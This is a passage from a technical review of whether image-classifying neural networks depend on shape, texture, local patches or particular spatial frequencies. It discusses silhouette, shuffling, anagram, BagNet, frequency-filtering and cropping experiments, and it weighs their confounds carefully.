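Two of the team's checks show that such scores depend little on shape alone. When the team traced the outlines of the same 40 silhouettes, the number correct fell to 3. When they kept the silhouettes and changed only the colour, it fell to 9 for red figures on white and 7 for white figures on black. The contours were the same every time, so the drop cannot be explained by the networks not knowing them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks do better on black figures because the training photographs include objects against a bright light, which look almost like silhouettes. They also suggest that the networks may treat a thin outline as the object itself, since wrong answers to the outlines included "hook" and "safety pin".

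Networks tend to fail on unfamiliar kinds of images, whatever cue is missing. These results fit that tendency, the confound that led Geirhos and colleagues to build their cue-conflict images. A network may therefore have learned more about shape than a low score on silhouettes or drawings suggests.

Many newer networks still have trouble with line drawings. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared 50 people with more than 1,000 models on contour images with varying numbers of gaps, and found that most models struggled on a task that people found fairly easy. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a related experiment with 12 possible answers. People and networks were perfect on the full-colour images, but some networks struggled even with complete contours. Once the contours had gaps, most networks scored slightly above chance, while people scored between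 roughly 20% and 80%, depending on the size of the gaps. Unfamiliarity may again be part of the reason, since a broken contour is even less like a photograph than a complete one.

### Scrambled parts and sawtooth edges

Baker and colleagues partly avoided the confound by starting with silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they cut each figure into parts and rearranged them, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge.

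VGG-19 still ranked the right class in its top five for five of the six scrambled figures, and for the sixth, the shirt, its output was "sweatshirt". It got none of the sawtooth figures right. People given one second to look named 23% of the scrambled figures and 92% of the sawtooth ones.

The network had recognised all six silhouettes in their original form, so the unfamiliarity of silhouettes can't explain this contrast. But the sawtooth edge added a new local pattern as well as removing local shape, and the network's answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, perhaps because the teeth resembled fur. The arrangement of the parts also had some effect, since the probability the network gave to the correct class was on average 2.26 times higher before scrambling than after. Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks do not appear to represent global shape at all, but six silhouettes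 and one network are too few to establish that. The experiment does show that VGG-19 could often recognise objects from local contours alone when people could not.

Another of their experiments suggests that how much a network relies on shape depends on the kind of object. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object. VGG-19 gave the shape class a higher probability than the texture class for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Many man-made objects have a distinctive local contour, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions. The surfaces of man-made objects also vary more, so texture may be less useful for telling them apart.

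### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues ran removal tests on photographs, with people and networks seeing the same images. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories and made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. It smooths surfaces and leaves strong edges fairly sharp.
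- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. The score is relative accuracy, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on intact ones:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}$$

A low value means the observer relied heavily on the missing cue. The values in the table are percentages. ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ConvMixer are convolutional networks, and ViT, DeiT and Swin are vision transformers. CLIP is a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions.

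| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93 | 42 | 90 | 96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
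| ConvMixer | 92 | 44 | 82 | 89 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| Swin | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed from the images and almost three quarters when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. After longer and more varied training, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, instead of 28%, so the loss does not come from the architecture alone. Overall, CLIP's results were closest to those of people.

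When two of the three cues (shape, texture and colour) were suppressed at once, a pretrained ResNet-50's accuracy was highest if shape remained, lower if texture remained, and close to zero if colour remained.

The benefit of modern training may be partly specific to this test. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which produces seams much like those in a shuffled image. According to the training settings Burgert and colleagues list, the four networks that kept 42% or less without local shape were all trained without CutMix, and every network that kept 44% or more was trained with it. The networks differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive, but Burgert and colleagues do warn that some training techniques resemble their suppression methods.

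The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people. A network had to give the correct category a probability above 50%, whereas a person only had to pick it from the list. When the team instead counted the network's highest-scoring category as its answer, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people. The order of the cues did not change, but the scoring rule accounted for most of the gap between people and ConvNeXtV2, the newest convolutional network in the comparison.

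The choice of photographs probably made texture look less important than it usually is. Most were the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which are likely to contain several strong cues, so losing one does little harm. The 16 categories are also broad. A network can tell a dog from a truck without seeing fur, but it may need the fur to tell one retriever from another. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the 38% loss of accuracy when a filter smoothed the image shows that the network also depends on surface detail.

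### How much each treatment removes

The two treatments were not about equally strong, so comparing the losses in accuracy they caused is not fair. Burgert and colleagues measured the strength of their treatments on 800 ImageNet photographs. The bilateral filter reduced the share of the image's energy in high frequencies, which carry fine detail, to 49% of its original value, and local variation in brightness to 55%. The 6 × 6 shuffle reduced their combined measure of shape to 18%. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore still lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

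The two percentages are on different scales, however. The shape measure compares edges position by position, so a dog's face moved intact to another corner counts as lost shape. There is also no obvious way to make the treatments equal. A stronger filter, the box blur, left 15% of the high-frequency share but also cut the shape measure to 36%. Gaussian blur was in between, with 31% and 66%. The team repeated the texture test with Gaussian blur on several datasets and got broadly the same pattern, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on the weakness of one filter.

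Shuffling also adds false edges to the image wherever two squares from different places meet. A 6 × 6 grid cuts a 224-pixel photograph into squares about 37 pixels wide. The team's measure of high-frequency energy doesn't capture the added edges, because they capped it at its original value. In a separate control, they copied only the seams, as lines two pixels wide, from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With a 4 × 4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% after real shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid, the corresponding figures were 54% and 7%.

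On these figures, the lines alone cause two fifths to half of the loss from shuffling. If the same holds for the 6 × 6 grid, which the control did not include, they would account for 30 to 35 of the 72 percentage points that ResNet-50 lost. The remaining 40 or so would still be about twice the 20 points it lost to the texture filter. This rough estimate may overstate the effect of false edges, since the lines also interrupt real contours. It suggests that local shape matters, but less than the 28% implies. The lines hardly affected ConvNeXtV2, which kept 91% even with the 8 × 8 grid, so almost all of its loss from shuffling comes from the broken-up content.

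### What counts as texture and what as local shape

Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is about words. The two teams would classify some image content differently:

| Image content | Geirhos and colleagues | Burgert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fur, grain, fine surface detail | Texture | Texture |
| A picture filled with small clocks | Texture | Largely local shape |
| The rim of a single wheel | Shape | Local shape |
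| The outline of a whole car | Shape | Global shape |

Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and shape as contours at any scale, including those of parts. An image of a crowd of clocks arguably fits both definitions, but they treat the surviving contours in such images as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues would therefore call a network that labels such an image "clock" texture-biased, while Burgert and colleagues would say it relies on local shape.

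Their treatments also don't separate the cues exactly as their definitions do. The bilateral filter preserves strong edges, so it may leave a zebra's stripes largely in place even though the stripes are a repetitive pattern. The 6 × 6 shuffle cuts through any texture whose elements are wider than 37 pixels. Zebra, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape in the shuffle test, presumably because their patterns survive inside the squares.

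Sizes in pixels describe this result more neutrally than the terms "shape" and "texture". The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when squares about 75 pixels wide were shuffled, and 28% when the squares were half as wide. Shuffling the smaller squares still leaves fine detail such as fur intact within them, so the network should have done well on them too if such detail were nearly enough for recognition. The drop is too large for the seams between squares alone to explain. The network seems to need content some tens of pixels across, such as a face, a wheel or a large patch of pattern.

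Both studies indicate that a standard ResNet-50 can classify images using fairly local content, and that people tolerate disruption of that content much better than the network does. The studies differ on how much of the content is surface pattern and how much is the contour of parts, and no available filter separates the two at that size. The title claim that these networks "are not biased towards texture" also goes beyond what a removal test can show, because the test measures reliance on a cue and not which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict.

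Cue-conflict tests and suppression tests can give consistent results. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 on ImageNet while also training it to imitate a network trained on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and therefore mostly edges. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-34, the new network chose shape much more often on cue-conflict images, and its accuracy fell faster as the shuffled squares got smaller. It also depended less on colour. Converting the images to greyscale cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 64.6%, and the ordinary network's from 73.9% to 62.4%. Kihara and colleagues nevertheless treat the two kinds of test as complementary, not interchangeable.

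### Whether the arrangement of parts matters

The 3 × 3 shuffle is a weak test of global shape, because people kept 97% of their accuracy on it. A square 75 pixels wide can contain a dog's whole head, which is enough for a person or a network to recognize the dog. Testing whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, which psychologists call configural shape, requires images that cannot be classified from their parts alone.

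Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, cut silhouettes of animals in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that each figure had the right local features in the wrong places. These "Frankenstein" figures impaired people's recognition but not the networks'. The method improves on the six scrambled silhouettes of 2018 because one cut and careful joining leave nearly all of the contour unchanged. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method changes nothing when the animal is symmetrical, and that a plain silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

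Their own test uses visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The team made them with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the model estimated which noise to remove to get closer to a wolf. It then made a second estimate for an elephant, using a copy of the image with the pieces rearranged. The pieces of the second estimate were moved back to the first arrangement and the two estimates were added, so that every piece fit both animals.

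The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores on a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With $N$ pairs, where $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures of pair $i$ and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ the correct answers, the Configural Shape Score of a network $f$ is

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

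where the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9, or 1.2%. A network that registered only which pieces were present would give both pictures the same answer, and would score exactly 0. Unlike the shape bias score, this one cannot rise merely because a network becomes worse at recognising texture.

ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.7%). ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, got 17 (23.6%). SigLIP, a transformer of the same design trained to match images with captions, got 56 (77.8%). The two transformers have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of parts. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, scored 61.1%. The best of the 86 models scored nearly as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters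 of a second.

A network might solve an anagram from small clues at the seams, where two pieces join into an ear or a claw. Doshi and colleagues tested this with networks that can use only patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. These networks got between one and four pairs right, which makes very small clues an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't rule out a clue 60 pixels wide, which would still be local in a 256-pixel picture.

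Unfamiliar image style is again a confound, though a milder one. The anagrams are paintings in black on a grey background. ResNet-50 was trained on photographs, while SigLIP was trained on captioned images, which may well have included many paintings. Some of the gap between them could therefore reflect familiarity with the style. The published scores do not separate failures to recognise the arrangement of parts from failures to recognise painted animals in general.

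The networks' internal features also make it less likely that style explains everything. Doshi and colleagues compared the features of two kinds of picture pairs: those with the same pieces but different animals, and those with the same animal but different pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces had more similar features than pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, another caption-trained transformer with a score of 77.8%, this was true in the early layers, but in the late layers pictures of the same animal were more similar.

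The researchers also intervened in DINOv2 directly by limiting which image patches could exchange information. The anagram score collapsed when patches in a middle layer could draw only on neighbours one or two patches away, but it hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant patches. ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone that DINOv2 solves the anagrams by relating distant parts of the picture, because the images and their style stayed the same.

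Training on stylised images, which sharply raises a network's shape bias, improved its anagram score little or not at all. The same was true of networks that pass on only the strongest activations in each layer. Across the 86 models, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64, so differences in shape bias account for about 41% of the variation in how well models recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts.

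## Networks limited to small patches, and images filtered by frequency

Shuffling tests use networks trained on whole photographs, and the seams created by shuffling disrupt their predictions. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) left the photographs intact and restricted the network instead. Their BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately and cannot relate patches to one another, so its accuracy shows how well a classifier can perform using local detail alone.

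### How a BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position, so it does not widen the receptive field. In the three versions they built, a unit in the last convolutional layer covers a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The input is 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covers about 2% of its area.

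The network computes 2,048 features for each patch, and a linear classifier turns them into one score per class. A patch that contains a beak, for instance, might get a high score for "flamingo". The network then averages each class's scores over all the patches. If $h(x_p)$ is the list of features for patch $p$, $w_c$ the list of weights for class $c$, and $P$ the number of patches, the class score is

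$$s_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot h(x_p)$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the positions of the patches cannot affect the answer. An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages over positions before its final layer, but each position already draws on a large part of the image.

The name refers to the bag-of-features classifiers used before deep learning, which counted local features and ignored their positions in the image. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

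| Network | Patch width in pixels | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | about 70% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | unrestricted | 92.9% |

BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet. BagNet-33 comes within about five percentage points of ResNet-50, though on these figures it makes 1.7 times as many errors. Its accuracy depends little on how strong the evidence in each patch is. When Brendel and Bethge replaced its patch scores with yes-or-no votes, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at some thresholds.

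Many of the most informative patches contain local shape rather than texture. BagNets identify flamingos by their beaks, grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck, and book jackets by the lettering. They often identify the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The accuracies in the table therefore support the claim that local content is nearly enough for ImageNet, but not the claim that texture alone is nearly enough. BagNets still depend a good deal on texture, since Geirhos and colleagues found that they do poorly when trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

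### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Brendel and Bethge suspected that ordinary networks follow a similar strategy. One of their tests uses the fact that a BagNet adds up its evidence. Let $\ell(x)$ be the score of a class for image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change that covers one small square. If the squares are far enough apart, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

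The left side is the drop in score from covering all the squares at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops from covering them one at a time. Suppose covering either wheel of a bicycle lowers a BagNet's score for "bicycle" by 2 points. Covering both then lowers it by 4. In a network that detects the wheels as a pair, the score might drop by 5 points when either wheel is covered, and still by only 5 when both are.

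Brendel and Bethge masked squares covering about a quarter of each image. They measured how well the change in a network's class score from masking all the squares at once agreed with the sum of the changes from masking each square separately. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

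BagNets can also predict which parts of an image matter to other networks. Covering the 100 squares that BagNet-17 rated most informative, each 8 pixels wide and together about 13% of the image, cut the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to its leading class to 0.26. Covering the squares chosen by the best of four standard methods with access to ResNet-50's own calculations cut it only to 0.38. The two networks therefore depend on many of the same parts of the image, but they may use them differently. A beak is a good clue both for a network that sees only small patches and for one that checks what the beak is attached to.

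The success of BagNets does not show that an unrestricted network uses only local cues. A BagNet can classify only by small patches, while ResNet-50 can learn both local and larger features from the same photographs. ResNet-50 solved more of Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams than networks limited to small patches did, which is some evidence that it learns both.

ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled squares about 37 pixels wide, but this doesn't settle whether it relies on more than small patches. A BagNet-33, which is limited to 33-pixel patches, would probably do badly on that test too, because a patch of that size fits inside such a square without crossing a seam in only 25 of 1,369 possible positions, or about 2%.

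### Objects scrambled into texture

Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on images made with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which produces a new image with the same Gram matrices as a photograph but a jumbled layout. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the photographs to 79.4% on the jumbled versions. Brendel and Bethge describe the jumbled versions as much harder for people. They could not run the test on ResNets and DenseNets because the synthesis fails with those networks, for reasons that were not fully understood.

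The test favours VGG-16 because the jumbled images reproduce the feature statistics of a VGG network, and so keep much of what such a network responds to, including intact pieces of the object. The result is good evidence that VGG-16 can do without the global layout, but weak evidence about networks in general. The networks that could not be tested were the ones that showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

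Similar limits apply to the linear classifier that Gatys and colleagues trained on Gram matrices, which came within a percentage point of the full VGG-19's accuracy. The classifier's accuracy rose with the depth of the layer that supplied the matrix, and it came this close only with the last pooling layer, whose features can cover the whole object. At that depth, the matrix is also larger than the feature maps it summarizes. It has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, while the 512 feature maps contain 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 values.

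Later work also casts doubt on the assumption that Gram matrices capture what people mean by texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "woven". For each of 12 convolutional networks, it grouped the pictures into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices. The clusters recovered at most about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, out of a possible $\log_2 47 \approx 5.5$. The clustering used no labels, so a classifier trained on them might recover more. Still, an object classifier that works from Gram matrices is not necessarily using texture in the everyday sense.

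### Dividing an image by frequency

Patches divide an image by position. Researchers can also divide it by fineness of detail, because any image is a sum of sine-wave stripe patterns, each with its own width, direction, strength and position. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark ground has a frequency of about one cycle per image, while hairs that repeat every 4 pixels complete 56 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide.

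A low-pass filter uses a Fourier transform to split an image into patterns of different frequencies, removes those above a chosen frequency and adds up the rest, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies instead, leaving faint edges and fine grain. In natural images, each doubling of frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. This is why people can often still recognise an image without its high frequencies.

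Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used such filters before the texture debate began. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images 32 pixels wide. They made a low-pass version and another that lacked a random tenth of the frequencies, nearly the same ones for every image. They chose both filters to keep the objects recognisable to people, and trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

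| Training images | Unfiltered test | Low-pass test | Random-filter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random-filter | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

The network trained on low-pass images had an error rate of only 6.4% on unfiltered ones, so the low frequencies contain nearly all the information the task requires. The network trained on unfiltered images could have relied on the same information, but its error rate more than quadrupled when the high frequencies were removed. The amount of information in a frequency band therefore doesn't determine how much a network depends on it.

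Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface regularities of the data rather than abstract concepts. The filters also leave visible artefacts, and the networks' unfamiliarity with these could explain part of the failure. Using 200 layers instead of 92 hardly narrowed the gap between test sets, but training on all three versions reduced it to about two points. Jo and Bengio regarded this as superficial robustness to the particular filters. That is plausible, but they did not test the networks on a new kind of filter, which could have confirmed it.

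### What networks can learn from fine detail

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents eight CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from their high-frequency parts alone but misclassified from their low-frequency parts. To people, the high-frequency parts are almost invisible and the low-frequency parts look nearly the same as the original images. The team selected these images to show that this can happen, so the images do not indicate how often it does.

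The same team trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of images, then tested them on ordinary images. With the division at a radius of 12 in the frequency spectrum, the low-frequency network reached 75.2% accuracy and the high-frequency network 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. Both networks had learned their training images almost perfectly. But the test was harder for the high-frequency network, because ordinary images contain strong low frequencies that were absent from its training images.

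*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, one network reached more than 50% accuracy with high-pass images whose content was nearly invisible to people until amplified. Another exceeded 30% with low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore carries a lot of class information, even if a network trained on it alone fails on ordinary images. Like BagNets, these networks had no other information to use.

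### Which corruptions affect which band

Yin and colleagues also used frequency to explain why training that helps with one kind of corruption can hurt with another. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies of the difference. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is much richer in high frequencies than natural images. Many kinds of blur also change mainly the high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast change mainly the low ones.

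They then trained one ResNet-50 on images with added noise and two others with a filter applied to the input. The low-pass filter kept about 4% of the frequency components, and the high-pass filter removed only the very lowest. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 44.9 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
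| Noise added | 74.3 | 69.6 | 52.9 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Low-pass filter | 70.8 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| High-pass filter | 75.0 | 39.8 | 44.1 | 64.6 | 49.1 |

The low-pass filter helped with noise and blur but hurt with fog and contrast, and the high-pass filter did the reverse. Because the team imposed the filters, this is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing networks. Relying on fine detail is also unlikely to be bad for robustness in general, since the effect depends on what the corruption damages.

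Frequency does not fully explain robustness to image corruptions, though. Training a CIFAR-10 network on random noise that had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, but did not look like fog, reduced its accuracy on the most severe fog from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### The frequencies that people and networks depend on

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies matter for classifying images by adding noise to one band at a time, a method called critical band masking. They converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added noise at up to four strengths to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

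For each band, the team found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the observer is sensitive to that band. A bell-shaped curve fitted to these seven thresholds gives the observer's "channel", whose bandwidth is its width at half its height. The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as in earlier studies of letters and simple stripes. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to almost 6. Noise at frequencies above and below the human channel therefore disrupted the networks, even though people could ignore it.

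Networks with narrower spatial-frequency channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, and Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether the correlation is causal.

Their finding that adversarial training widens the channel may depend on how they measured it. Adversarially trained networks already do badly on low-contrast images, so very little noise in any band can push them below 50% accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* repeated the test on 48 ResNet-50s and scored each one relative to its own accuracy on noise-free, low-contrast images. By this measure, adversarially trained networks had some of the narrowest channels. The correction doesn't remove the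 basic difference between people and ordinary networks, but it undermines the claim that adversarial training increases that difference.

Convolutional networks also differ in which image frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that this sensitivity varies with the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

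In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether moving a network towards the human band has the expected benefits. Among networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, those that relied more on the human band resisted adversarial changes better, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The team then trained other networks to favour that band directly, by scrambling the remaining frequencies in some of the training images. Resistance did not improve and sometimes got worse, and the networks' internal representations became at most slightly more similar to human ones. The preferred frequencies seem to be a by-product of more human-like features. Since even a near-perfect correlation does not seem to have been causal here, the weaker one between bandwidth and shape bias is not good evidence of a cause.

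### Why high frequency is not the same as texture

Fur, grain and other fine surface detail have high frequencies, so a filter that removes high frequencies also removes much of the texture. Coarse texture can remain, however. A zebra with 20 stripes across the picture has a texture of about 20 cycles per image, which can pass through the low-pass filter that Yin and colleagues used. Removing high frequencies also removes some of the shape, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies as well as low ones, and a whisker two pixels wide consists largely of high frequencies.

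The strength of each frequency also does not specify where things are in an image. That depends on the phases, which are the positions of the stripe patterns relative to one another. Randomising the phases while keeping every strength the same turns a cat into a cloudy pattern with no outline. The failed fog experiment is a practical example of the same problem.

Human vision is a further reason not to equate shape with low frequency. People mostly go by shape, yet they depend most on frequencies of 28 to 56 cycles per image. These are fairly fine patterns, repeating every 4 to 8 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

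*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* defined low-frequency bias as accuracy on low-pass images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over four filters. Its correlation with shape bias was 0.66. But learning to ignore texture did not make a ResNet-50 depend more on coarse detail. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency bias of 0.56, compared with 0.21 and 0.63 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

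### Frequency shortcuts

A network can sometimes identify a class from only a few frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for such frequencies in networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They divided the frequency spectrum into large blocks, tried many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and kept the selections that let the network classify a given class best. They then repeated the search inside those selections with smaller blocks. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum remained, since $0.6^6 \approx 0.047$. If the network still recognised enough of the class's test images from these frequencies alone, they counted the class as having a frequency shortcut.

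Both convolutional networks and transformers had learned such shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures. These shortcuts helped on out-of-distribution images that kept their texture and hurt on sketches and other renditions. A shortcut fails only where its cue is missing, which refines the earlier view that reliance on surface detail is simply a weakness. A test set that preserves texture can therefore make a network look more general than it is.

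The criterion probably overstates how much networks depend on these frequencies. It measures how often the network recognises the right class after filtering, but not how often it gives the same label to filtered images of other classes. A filter that made the network label every image "zebra" would therefore pass the test for that class. Other sets of frequencies may also be enough for recognition. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found that a network can learn shortcuts and still perform well if they do not prevent it from learning other features.

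## Training experiments on where the texture bias comes from

A network's preference for texture could come from convolution, with its small filters, from the ImageNet photographs, from their labels, or from the way the photographs are altered during training. Tests on trained networks cannot show which of these is responsible, so Hermann and colleagues varied them in turn and measured the effect on the cue-conflict test.

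### Learning shape when the labels require it

If convolution itself favoured texture, networks should learn texture more easily than shape even when trained to name the shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on three sets of images with independent shape and texture labels, once to name the shape and once to name the texture. The first set consisted of the cue-conflict images. The second consisted of Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter counted as the shape and the small one as the texture. The team drew each of the 650 pairs of different letters at five positions and at random tilts, which gave 3,250 images. In the third set, taken from ImageNet-C, the object was the shape and the type of corruption, such as snow or motion blur, was the texture.

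The Navon figures allow the fairest comparison, because the two tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. The test images for the shape task used small letters that were absent from training, so the networks could not have memorised combinations. BagNet-17, which uses 17-pixel patches, learned the small letters better than the large ones, so naming the large letter required information from a wider area. The other two sets are harder to interpret, since nobody knows how much shape and texture information the images retain.

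So convolution does not prevent a network from learning global shape. But in these experiments only one cue predicted the label. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, shape and texture both predict it, and a network that could learn either might still rely on texture. The small letters are also local shapes rather than surface textures like fur.

### How random crops hide the outline

In standard ImageNet training, the network rarely receives a whole photograph. Each time a photograph is used, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. All areas in that range are equally likely, so about 46% of the crops cover less than half of the photograph. A cat that fills the picture may appear as an ear and a cheek in one crop and as a flank in the next. Both crops are labeled "cat" and contain fur, but neither contains the cat's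 outline. Cropping therefore makes the outline a less reliable cue, but hardly changes how reliable the fur is.

Hermann and colleagues trained four networks with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
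| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

ResNet-50 gave more shape answers with centre crops than with random crops (16.3% of images against 11.7%) and fewer texture answers (41.1% against 48.4%). As the minimum area of the random crops increased in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell.

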